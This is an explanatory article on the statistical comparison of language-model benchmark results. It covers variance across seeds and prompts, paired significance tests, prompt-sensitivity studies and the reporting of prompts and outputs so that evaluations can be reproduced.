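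In Epoch AI's test of prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, scores ranged from 74% to 80%. This 6-point difference is only 1.4 standard errors, and chance alone makes the gap between the best and worst of several settings larger than a typical gap between two settings. However, every setting used the same 198 questions, so the standard error formula overstates the error. Stronger evidence that the range could be due to chance is that Epoch AI saw variation of the same size when it repeated a single set-up. The test shows no sign of a prompt effect, but it was too small to rule out an effect of 2 or 3 points, and many claimed leads are no larger than that.

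The right confidence interval also depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. The interval for the second is larger because it includes variation from the choice of benchmark questions, so two models may differ significantly on GPQA Diamond but not on similar questions in general. A claim that the new model is better at graduate-level science needs the larger interval.

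### Repeated runs

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much scores vary when only the random seed changes, the number that determines a run's random choices. They ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (another set of competition problems) and MATH-500. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. Scores varied most on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which have only 30 and 40 questions, so a single AIME question is worth 3.3 points.

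The 15-point figure is probably the difference between the highest and lowest scores, not a standard deviation. The standard deviation of a score based on thirty independent answers cannot exceed 9.1 points, and the largest the team lists for AIME 2024 in its main results is 8.9.

Ordinary variation between runs can be mistaken for an improvement. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The difference between two single runs therefore has a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so comparing them could easily show a 7-point improvement in an unchanged model. On MATH-500, the same model's standard deviation was only 0.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on small benchmarks, and ten runs would give this model's AIME 2024 average a standard error of 1.5 points. They re-evaluated claimed gains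 from reinforcement learning and found that several were no larger than the variation between runs.

Repeated runs only help up to a point. Write $x_i$ for the model's chance of answering question $i$ correctly and $K$ for the number of runs. Miller splits the squared standard error into two parts, which for right-or-wrong questions are

$$
\text{SE}^2=\frac{1}{n}\Big(\underbrace{\text{Var}(x)}_{\text{choice of questions}}+\underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}[x(1-x)]}{K}}_{\text{sampling of answers}}\Big)
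$$

More runs shrink only the part of the squared error that is divided by $K$. In Miller's example, the chances $x_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one run, two runs cut the squared error by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove the sampling error with fewer runs. Suppose the questions are true-or-false and the model's chances of answering them correctly have the same even spread. At temperature 0 the model always gives its likelier answer, so each chance becomes 0 or 1. The sampling error disappears, but the error from the choice of questions grows by the same amount, and further runs can no longer reduce the total.

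### Comparing the models question by question

Two models that take the same test tend to find the same questions hard. A *paired* test uses this by comparing their answers to each question instead of their average scores. In this invented case, both models answer 1,000 questions:

| | Old model right | Old model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New model right | 600 | 100 |
| New model wrong | 60 | 240 |

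The new model scores 70% and the old one 66%. The 840 questions on which they agree contribute nothing to the 4-point gap, which comes entirely from the other 160. Write $b$ for the number of questions that only the new model solved, here 100, and $c$ for the number that only the old model solved, here 60. The paired standard error is

$$
\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}=\frac{\sqrt{160-1.6}}{1000}\approx0.013
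$$

The standard error of the gap is about 1.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 6.5 points. The formula for independent scores would give a standard error of 2.1 points, and the gap would fall just short of significance.

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, reaches the same verdict from the disagreements alone:

$$
\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{40^2}{160}=10
$$

If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and this statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time and reach 10 or more about 0.2% of the time. When there are few disagreements, it is safer to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly, as *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends.

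Kübler and colleagues wanted to detect small losses of accuracy in models compressed to reduce running costs. A compressed model and its original typically disagree on about 10% of questions, so at 50% accuracy, treating their scores as independent overstates the standard error of the difference by a factor of about 2.2. Using the paired test, the team showed that a drop of only 0.79 points in a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, measured over several benchmarks, was almost certainly real. Models from different developers disagree more often, so pairing helps less.

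Even with a paired test, a small gap on a small benchmark may not be statistically significant. *DRBENCHER* (2026) applies McNemar's test to 268 questions that require a model to identify something, look up its properties and do a calculation. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1% and Gemini Flash 18.4%, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time ($p=0.243$). Claude's lead over GPT-5.2, which scored 10.6%, was clearly significant.

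If each model has answered every question several times, researchers can average each model's scores on each question, then pair these averages by subtracting one model's from the other's. The standard error of the gap is the standard deviation of these differences divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows the effect on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models scoring near 50%, a gap has to be about 11 points to be significant without pairing or averaging, about 8 points with either one, and between 2 and 4 points with both.

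### When only the old average is available

A published average doesn't allow a paired test, because the test needs the old model's answer to each question. Suppose a paper reports only that the old model scored 66% on the 1,000 questions above, and the new model scores 70%. The number of questions that only the new model solved could be anything from 40 to 340, with 40 fewer solved only by the old model:

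| Solved only by the new model | Solved only by the old model | Paired standard error (points) | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0.6 | 40 |
| 100 | 60 | 1.3 | 10 |
| 340 | 300 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The gap is highly significant in the top row and not significant in the bottom row, although the two averages are the same in every row. Researchers can tell which case applies only by checking released outputs or rerunning the evaluation.

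Without either, they can use the formula for independent scores, which needs only the averages and the number of questions. It usually overstates the standard error of the gap, because models tend to find the same questions hard. Wang offers a rule of thumb that usually gives a smaller estimate, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the paired standard error of a gap is about the same as the ordinary standard error of one model's score. In the invented case, the rule gives 1.4 points, close to the true 1.3. For models near 77% on GPQA Diamond, it gives 3 points, so a gap would need to be about 6 points to be statistically significant. The rule has exceptions, so it is better for judging someone else's table than for supporting a new claim.

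None of these tests removes the confound, so a significant gap between scores from different prompts may still be due to the prompt.

### Intervals over several prompts

Even a matched comparison with a significant paired test shows only that the new model is ahead under the prompt that both models received. To find out whether it is ahead more generally, researchers can run both models under several prompts and look at how the gap varies. Suppose five prompts give gaps of +6, +1, +4, −2 and +3 points. The mean gap $\bar{G}$ is 2.4 points, and the standard deviation $s$ is 3.05. With $V$ prompts, the 95% interval is

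$$
\bar{G}\pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{V}}=2.4\pm2.78\times\frac{3.05}{\sqrt{5}}
$$

or from about −1.4 to 6.2 points. The multiplier $t$ is 2.78 instead of 1.96 because five gaps give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The new model led under four of the five prompts, but the interval includes zero, so this is not enough to show that it is ahead on average. If ten prompts gave the same mean and standard deviation, the interval would run from 0.2 to 4.6.

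The calculation uses the gaps rather than the separate scores, so only random sampling and the interaction between model and prompt widen the interval.

The interval assumes that the five prompts are like a random draw from a population of prompts. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) describes the relevant theory of how far a score carries over to other conditions the researcher considers equally acceptable. Researchers therefore have to say which prompts they would have accepted. If all five are rewordings of one zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt, the interval applies to other such rewordings, but not to few-shot prompts or requests for a direct answer. It also doesn't apply if the researchers chose the five because those prompts favoured the new model.

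Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, proposes grouping prompts only if they have the same task, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. On MMLU, four prompts that met these conditions gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and prompt wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance of the estimated average. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the token limit cut off many of the replies. Including this prompt and counting the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the share due to prompt wording to 70%. A single faulty prompt can therefore make an interval too wide to be useful, so it is better to fix or exclude it than to treat its effect as ordinary variation.

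The five-prompt interval also holds the questions fixed, since every prompt was tested on the same ones. An interval for new prompts and new questions has to include both sources of error. In a simplified version of Messing's formula, the variance of the mean gap is

$$
\text{Var}(\bar{G})=\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_P^2}{V}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{nV}
$$

Here $\sigma_Q$ measures how much the gap varies between questions, $\sigma_P$ how much it varies between prompts, and $\sigma_R$ all other variation, including random sampling. The prompt term doesn't contain $n$, so it stays the same however many questions the benchmark has. In the invented example with 1,000 questions, the 4-point gap was about three times its standard error of 1.3 points. If the gap also varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the researchers tested only one prompt, the combined standard error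 is about 3.3 points and the gap is no longer statistically significant.

Treating 1,000 questions under five prompts as 5,000 separate questions would be a mistake, because a question that is hard under one prompt is usually hard under the others. Miller shows how large the resulting error can be using MGSM, which contains 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. Counting all 2,500 versions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, but accounting for the repeated problems gave 1.62 points.

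Messing applied the same reasoning to agent harnesses, using results for 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The leaderboard's intervals reflect only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. A model's score also depended on how well the harness suited it. This effect had a standard deviation of about 3.5 points for one model, so about 5 points for the gap between two. When Messing included this effect and the variation from the choice of tasks in the intervals, they no longer separated any of the neighbouring pairs.

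A team can test more prompts without making more model calls. Messing compared several ways to spend a fixed number of calls on MMLU. Asking each question three times with the same prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that first used more questions and then added prompts. A reasoning benchmark usually has a fixed set of questions, so a team planning ten runs could use ten prompts once each instead of one prompt ten times. This averages out both sampling error and prompt error, but it can't show how much of the variation came from each. Messing did not test open-ended reasoning tasks, where the balance between the two kinds of error could be different.

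### Brittlebench

The largest of these experiments on prompt sensitivity is *Brittlebench*, in which Romanou and colleagues made 15 kinds of change to benchmark questions without changing the correct answers. The changes fall into four groups:

- **Word damage:** typos, missing common words, split or merged words, and extra spaces.
- **Padding:** five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the text.
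- **Added text:** a persona for the model, an emotional appeal, or an explanatory paraphrase.
- **Paraphrase:** three kinds of rewording by GPT-4o.

To check that the damaged questions were still answerable, the team used GPT-5 to compare 2,400 of them with the originals. GPT-5 flagged only five as having lost information needed for the answer, and human experts agreed with its classifications on 94% of a smaller sample.

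The main experiment covered eight models and six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, GPQA, MathQA and LogiQA, which tests logical reasoning. The table shows each model's average score on the original questions with no examples in the prompt, and how many points it lost under the most harmful change in each group.

| Model | Original score (%) | Word damage | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
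|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

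Word damage lowered every model's score by a similar amount, so it would distort a comparison between models less than padding would. Qwen3 8B led GPT-5 by 4.5 points on the original questions but trailed by 11.2 when the text was in quotation marks. The losses are somewhat exaggerated because each is the worst of several results.

Romanou and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in a model's answers comes from the questions and how much from the changes to them. Write $Y$ for whether an answer is correct (1 or 0), $D$ for the question and $P$ for the version of the prompt. The variance splits into

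$$
\text{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\text{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y\mid D]\big)}_{\text{item part}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\text{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\big]}_{\text{prompt part}}
$$

The item part is large if the model gets the same questions right and the same ones wrong in every version, and the prompt part is large if whether it gets a question right depends on the version. The prompt part was about half of the total for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial models. By benchmark, the prompt part was over half on MMLU and GPQA, while the item part was larger on the other four.

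These shares differ from the 2.7% that Messing found on MMLU partly because Messing's figure describes the variance of an average score, while *Brittlebench* describes single answers. Suppose a model scores 70% on 1,000 questions and half of the variance in its answers comes from the prompt. If the answers switch independently of one another, most of the switches cancel out, and the average score varies between prompts by only about 1 point. Messing also left the questions undamaged, unlike *Brittlebench*.

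A single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases, but this figure covers only the six open-weight models and counts any swap, even between neighbours with nearly equal scores. The rank correlations better show how serious the changes were. With six models, one swap between neighbours gives a correlation of 0.94. Without examples in the prompt, the average correlation with the original ranking was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation and 0.82 for typos, but only 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks. With examples, most of the rankings were more stable.

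Romanou and colleagues ran each model only once per version of a question, so they can't separate the effect of the prompt from random sampling. An answer that switched from right to wrong after a typo might also have switched in a second run of the original question. They therefore call the part they attribute to the prompt an upper bound. The 63% figure has the same weakness, since some rankings would probably have changed if the same prompts had been rerun.

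GPT-5 probably scored lower than Qwen3 4B on the original questions because it was run at the minimal reasoning setting. Its losses at that setting are weak evidence of how sensitive it is when it reasons at length. The team separately gave Claude Opus 4.5 damaged questions with and without a chain-of-thought prompt. Word damage lowered its score by 2.4 points with the prompt and 2.8 points without it. The difference was statistically significant but small, so reasoning made this model only slightly less sensitive.

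The team also tested two open-weight models on GSM8K, where the models had to write out an answer. Qwen3 32B beat Llama 3.3 70B on the original questions, 65.1% to 53.8%, but lost with padding, 20.5% to 49.2%. These scores are suspiciously low, since the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B has reached 77% in the same evaluation software with five examples in the prompt. Much of the reversal may therefore come from the software failing to extract the models' answers.

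The most damaging changes are also unlike the ways two research teams' prompts differ. By default, *Brittlebench* gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, and no team would knowingly run a benchmark that way. Teams do differ in line breaks and punctuation, so the padding results are more relevant, although five quotation marks at each end is extreme. Ordinary rewording did the least harm, and every model except GPT-5 lost at most 1.2 points. However, GPT-4o reworded the questions themselves, while research teams usually leave the questions alone and change the instructions, the examples or the answer format.

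## Reporting prompts and outputs so that others can check them

Any published score may become the baseline in another paper. Researchers then need the original prompt to rerun the evaluation, and the old model's answer to each question to run a paired test. A team that publishes only a benchmark's name and an average score provides neither the prompt nor the answers.

### What to publish

With the following items, an outsider can repeat an evaluation or find out what went wrong in it.

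| Item | Error it lets a reader detect |
|---|---|
| Exact text sent to the model for each question, after all templates are applied | A missing chat template, or a request for reasoning that the paper doesn't mention |
| System message | An instruction that only one of the models received |
| Solved examples, in order | Examples whose style or layout lowers one model's score |
| Exact model version, provider and date of the run | A score that belongs to a different model with a similar name, or a provider's faulty set-up |
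| Sampling settings and number of attempts | A majority vote compared with single answers |
| Token limit | Replies that stop before the answer |
| Extraction and scoring code | Correct answers that the program missed, or wrong ones that it credited |
| Software version | A change of prompt or scoring method under the same task name |
| Output for each question | Empty replies and failed requests that count as wrong answers |

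*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) presents a public archive that stores each benchmark question separately from the input the model received, so anyone can see what the templates and default settings added. A team testing an open model can save the full input, including the chat template, but a team testing a commercial model can usually save only the request it sent, because the company's servers add the template.

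Readers can find errors in a model's outputs that they would miss in its average score. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared their scores with the official ones question by question. On a synthetic reasoning benchmark, Pythia's official replies were empty and scored zero, but in the rerun it wrote real replies and scored slightly above zero. From the averages alone, Pythia would have looked like a weak model. On another benchmark, the two runs had used different questions because a change in the data-processing software had altered the order of the rows.

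Published outputs also let others correct old scores if a benchmark turns out to be faulty. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes OpenAI's July 2026 audit of the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. About 30% of the tasks were broken, but OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task. With those verdicts and every model's result on each task, anyone could recalculate the old scores using only the sound tasks, without rerunning any models.

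### Why a description in words is not enough

If a paper describes its prompt only as "five-shot, chain of thought", readers can't tell which five examples the team used, which of the 120 possible orders they were in, who wrote the reasoning in them, or whether they appeared as plain text or as earlier turns of a chat.

Two scores with the same description can come from very different tests. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) collects published scores for the same models on ARC-Challenge. The Open LLM Leaderboard and Meta both used 25 examples, but the leaderboard used the cloze format, while Meta listed the answer options in the prompt. The last row gives the results from OLMES, the evaluation standard that the paper proposes.

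| Source of the ARC-Challenge scores (%) | Examples | Format | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 25 | Cloze | 59.4 | 60.2 | 0.8 |
| Meta's Llama 3 model card | 25 | Multiple choice | 67.6 | 78.6 | 11.0 |
| OLMES | 5 | Multiple choice | 67.3 | 79.3 | 12.0 |

"25-shot ARC-Challenge" accurately describes both of the first two tests, but Llama 3 8B is barely ahead in one and leads by 11 points in the other. The OLMES scores are within a point of Meta's even though OLMES uses only five examples, so the answer format probably accounts for most of the difference.

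The exact text of a prompt shows small details that are almost never included in a methods section. For example, OLMES puts a space before the letter of each answer option, because most models represent a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space as different tokens. With the extra space, the letter in the list is the same token as the one the model has to produce after "Answer:".

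Reporting of sampling settings can be just as incomplete. In the original SWE-bench paper, the researchers wrote that they used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and generated one solution per task. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) gives this half marks because the SWE-bench paper does not identify the software that ran its open model. The SWE-bench paper also omits the evaluation date.

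### A model disclosure

In this invented example, a team reports a comparison of its new model, Alder 8B, with two older models on MATH-500:

> We ran Alder 8B and Birch 8B ourselves on all 500 questions. We copied Cedar 9B's score of 75.8% from its developer's report, which does not give the prompt, so we do not rank Cedar against the other two. We tried the same six zero-shot prompts on Alder and Birch, using 300 questions from outside the test set, and kept the best prompt for each model. With these prompts, Alder solved 392 test questions (78.4%) and Birch solved 363 (72.6%). Alder solved 58 questions that Birch missed, and Birch solved 29 that Alder missed. The gap is 5.8 points, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 9.4 that does not include variation between prompts. Birch's developer reports 71.0% with a different prompt. With that prompt, we measured 70.6% for Birch and 76.2% for Alder.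 Both models ran on our own machines at a temperature of 0.6, with one answer per question and a limit of 32,000 tokens. Three of Alder's replies and eleven of Birch's reached the limit without an answer, and we counted them as wrong. No requests failed. The attached files give the exact model and software versions, all the prompts we tried with their scores, the full text sent for every test question, every reply, and the extraction code.

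A reader can test the claim with these numbers. If all eleven of Birch's unfinished replies were counted as correct and all of Alder's as wrong, Alder would still lead by 3.6 points. Each model was tested with the same number of prompts, so picking the best one shouldn't favour Alder much. The result with Birch's published prompt shows that Alder's lead doesn't depend on the new prompts.

Publishing a prompt lets readers see the confound but doesn't remove it. If Cedar's developer later released its prompt, readers would learn how it differs from Alder's, but not how many points the difference accounts for. To find out, somebody would still have to run Alder with Cedar's prompt, or Cedar with Alder's.

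OpenAI tested its reasoning models o1 and o3 on a virology benchmark, and both scored 59%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, note that OpenAI's report on o3 states the answer format, in which the model picks a single option. The test's creators later ran both models in their recommended format, which requires a model to find every correct option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed its format, but the 9-point gap appeared only when the test's creators reran the models.

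### How often the information is missing

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences in *Measuring what Matters*, the largest review of benchmark design. Only 16.0% of the papers, about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review includes little about prompts and doesn't count how many papers left them out.

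Reviews in particular fields have counted how many studies report their prompts. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* covers 246 radiology studies, of which 101 (41.1%) gave their full prompts, 64 (26.0%) gave none, and 68 (27.6%) named the exact model version. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* found better reporting in 137 studies of medical advice from chatbots. Full prompts were available for 93 of them (67.9%) and full replies for 65 (47.4%).

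Papers rarely say how many prompts the researchers tried. Only one of the 137 health-advice studies described a prompt-testing stage. In a sample of 286 software engineering papers, *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) found that 53.5% didn't indicate whether the researchers had refined their prompts. Some of these researchers may have used the first prompt they wrote, but readers can't tell them apart from researchers who tried fifty and reported the best.

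*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), the biggest of these audits, used a language model to extract settings from the full text of 4,766 papers that test language models in medicine, law, education and other fields. Of the papers where a prompting strategy applies, 71.9% report one. The term "zero-shot" alone can count as a strategy, so far fewer papers may give the exact prompt. In a smaller study that *Frontier Lag* cites, 49.1% of 159 medical papers gave it. Gringras and Salahshoor could check 3,052 papers for every applicable setting, including reasoning mode and tool use, and 36 of them (1.18%) reported every one. Of the 524 papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, only 111 reported whether it was on.

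Most of these papers apply existing models rather than introduce new ones. The best evidence about results on public leaderboards and in developers' reports comes from *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which examined 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric. Of these, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked basic settings, usually the temperature or the token limit. The paper's basic check doesn't require the prompt, so even the other 3.5% may not include it.

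Developers seem to disclose less than outsiders. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both a developer and an outside group had reported, the developers' entries contained none of these settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Developers probably disclose more than this, because Ghosh and colleagues take their results from a shared database, which may not include settings that a developer publishes in a separate document, as Meta did with its token limits for Llama 3.1.

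Reed and colleagues checked the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk. None gave full details of elicitation or an example question from any of the tests, though they were among the most detailed reports available in spring 2025. Wan and Klyman (2025) conclude in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that companies across the industry tend to publish evaluation results, but that the methods are often unclear and the results hard to reproduce.

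### Ways to standardise evaluations

Shared evaluation software such as lm-evaluation-harness reduces what a paper has to disclose, because it gives researchers the same code for loading questions, building prompts and scoring replies. But they still choose the task variant, the number of examples and whether to apply the chat template, and the defaults can change between versions.

A *fixed template* removes most of those choices. OLMES specifies the prompts for ten multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC-Challenge. For each benchmark, Gu and colleagues selected five examples by hand and balanced the correct answers among the answer letters. For most benchmarks with more than 1,500 questions, they fixed a random sample of 1,000 so that every team tests the same questions.

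OLMES also settles how to score the cloze format, in which the program compares the probabilities of complete answers. A longer answer usually has a lower probability simply because it contains more tokens. For some benchmarks, OLMES corrects for this by dividing the log-probability by the number of characters. For others, including ARC-Challenge, it uses

$$
\ln\frac{P(a\mid q)}{P(a\mid u)}
$$

where $a$ is the answer, $q$ is the prompt with the question, and $u$ is just the word "Answer:". This measures how much the question raises the answer's probability. Gu and colleagues compared four scoring methods on 15 models. On ARC-Challenge, their choice averaged only 0.2 points below the best method for each model, so a shared rule costs little accuracy there.

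The 2024 version of OLMES is for base models and doesn't cover tasks where the model writes out its reasoning, so it can't standardise a comparison of reasoning models on GSM8K or AIME. Even a carefully documented fixed template can suit one model better than another.

An independent evaluator runs every model itself, so it doesn't need to copy scores from developers. The company Artificial Analysis says in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that it gives all models the same zero-shot prompts and publishes the templates. It uses a temperature of 0 for ordinary models and 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the developer recommends another value. Ordinary models can write up to 16,384 tokens, and reasoning models get the maximum their developer allows. If a request fails, the company resends it up to 30 times and then reviews the question by hand. This would prevent many of the faults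 that lower a baseline in an ordinary rerun.

Each benchmark still has only one standard prompt, though, and nobody outside the company knows how a different prompt would change the ranking. Researchers who want to add their own model to the table have to reproduce the company's set-up exactly. They also have to check the benchmark's name, because the company's HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions and the full Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500, so a score on one isn't a baseline for the other.

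A *reporting format* lets evaluators choose their own prompts but standardises how they record their evaluations. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers and other specialists, runs Evaluation Cards, a website that combines results from many sources. If a setting is missing, the site never guesses it and shows beside the score that it is missing. If two sources report the same model on the same benchmark and their scores differ by more than 5%, the site flags the difference and lists the settings that don't match.

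Of the 181 groups of results with more than one reporting organisation, 94 exceeded that threshold. Some of these differences will be due to chance, because the flag does not account for sampling error. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, however, only one party had reported a score, so no comparison was possible. Ghosh and colleagues also chose not to set a pass mark or rank developers by how much they disclose, so a developer that leaves every field blank faces no penalty beyond the embarrassment of a visibly empty record.

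*EvalCards* (2025), a separate proposal with a similar name, criticises existing model cards because their format doesn't require developers to link each score to its prompt and metric. The database behind Evaluation Cards can store the prompt and reply for every question, but these files are optional. Batzner and colleagues found that, on average across the database's 31 source formats, only 23% of entries included the temperature.

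### Objections to disclosure

One objection to publishing prompts and outputs is that they contain test questions, and often correct solutions, which developers may collect as training data. Later models could then score well by memorising them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* suggests keeping some questions private, giving data only to verified researchers, or waiting for a fixed period before release. It also argues that a public record of test questions helps developers remove them from training data, though this only works if developers choose to do so. For public benchmarks, Bean and colleagues recommend including a canary string, a unique piece of text that makes copies of the test easy to find and filter out.

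A team can also publish its prompt template with a blank where the question goes. This reveals the instructions, examples and required answer format without exposing the test questions. Artificial Analysis publishes the prompts for AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office work, with blanks for the task details.

A prompt template doesn't show errors in the questions themselves. In Manik and Wang's copy of TruthfulQA, the correct answer was always in position A, and a reader could have noticed this only from the completed prompts and the answer key. For a private benchmark, an outside auditor should inspect both.

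Companies may also want to keep their prompts secret because the prompts took work to develop or would reveal something about a product. Some launch announcements disclose even less. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal programming benchmark, against 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but nobody outside the company can verify that lead because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI did not describe the tasks or how it had checked them.

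STREAM accepts a statement from a third party when a developer withholds details because they are sensitive. An auditor with access to a secret prompt could confirm that both models received the same prompt and that the extraction program worked for both. But other researchers still couldn't run a new model with that prompt, so the score would remain a poor baseline. A company can solve this by also reporting a score from a public template, which requires one more run and doesn't reveal the company's own prompt.

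The objection that developers can train for a fixed template is harder to answer. Once a prompt becomes the standard, a developer can train a model on thousands of similar questions in the same format, which will raise its score even if it reasons no better. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' results suggest that something like this has already happened with multiple-choice questions, since the newer models' 12-point lead on ARC-Challenge disappeared in the cloze format.

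Developers can train models on a prompt template once it is public. Evaluators can reduce this problem by also testing every model with a few unpublished variants of the template and releasing them after the run. If a model's lead shrinks with the variants, part of the lead probably came from familiarity with the standard format. The variants have to be replaced for the next round because developers can train on them too. The problem mainly affects prompts that people will use again, since a prompt released after a one-off comparison can't have influenced the training of the models in it.
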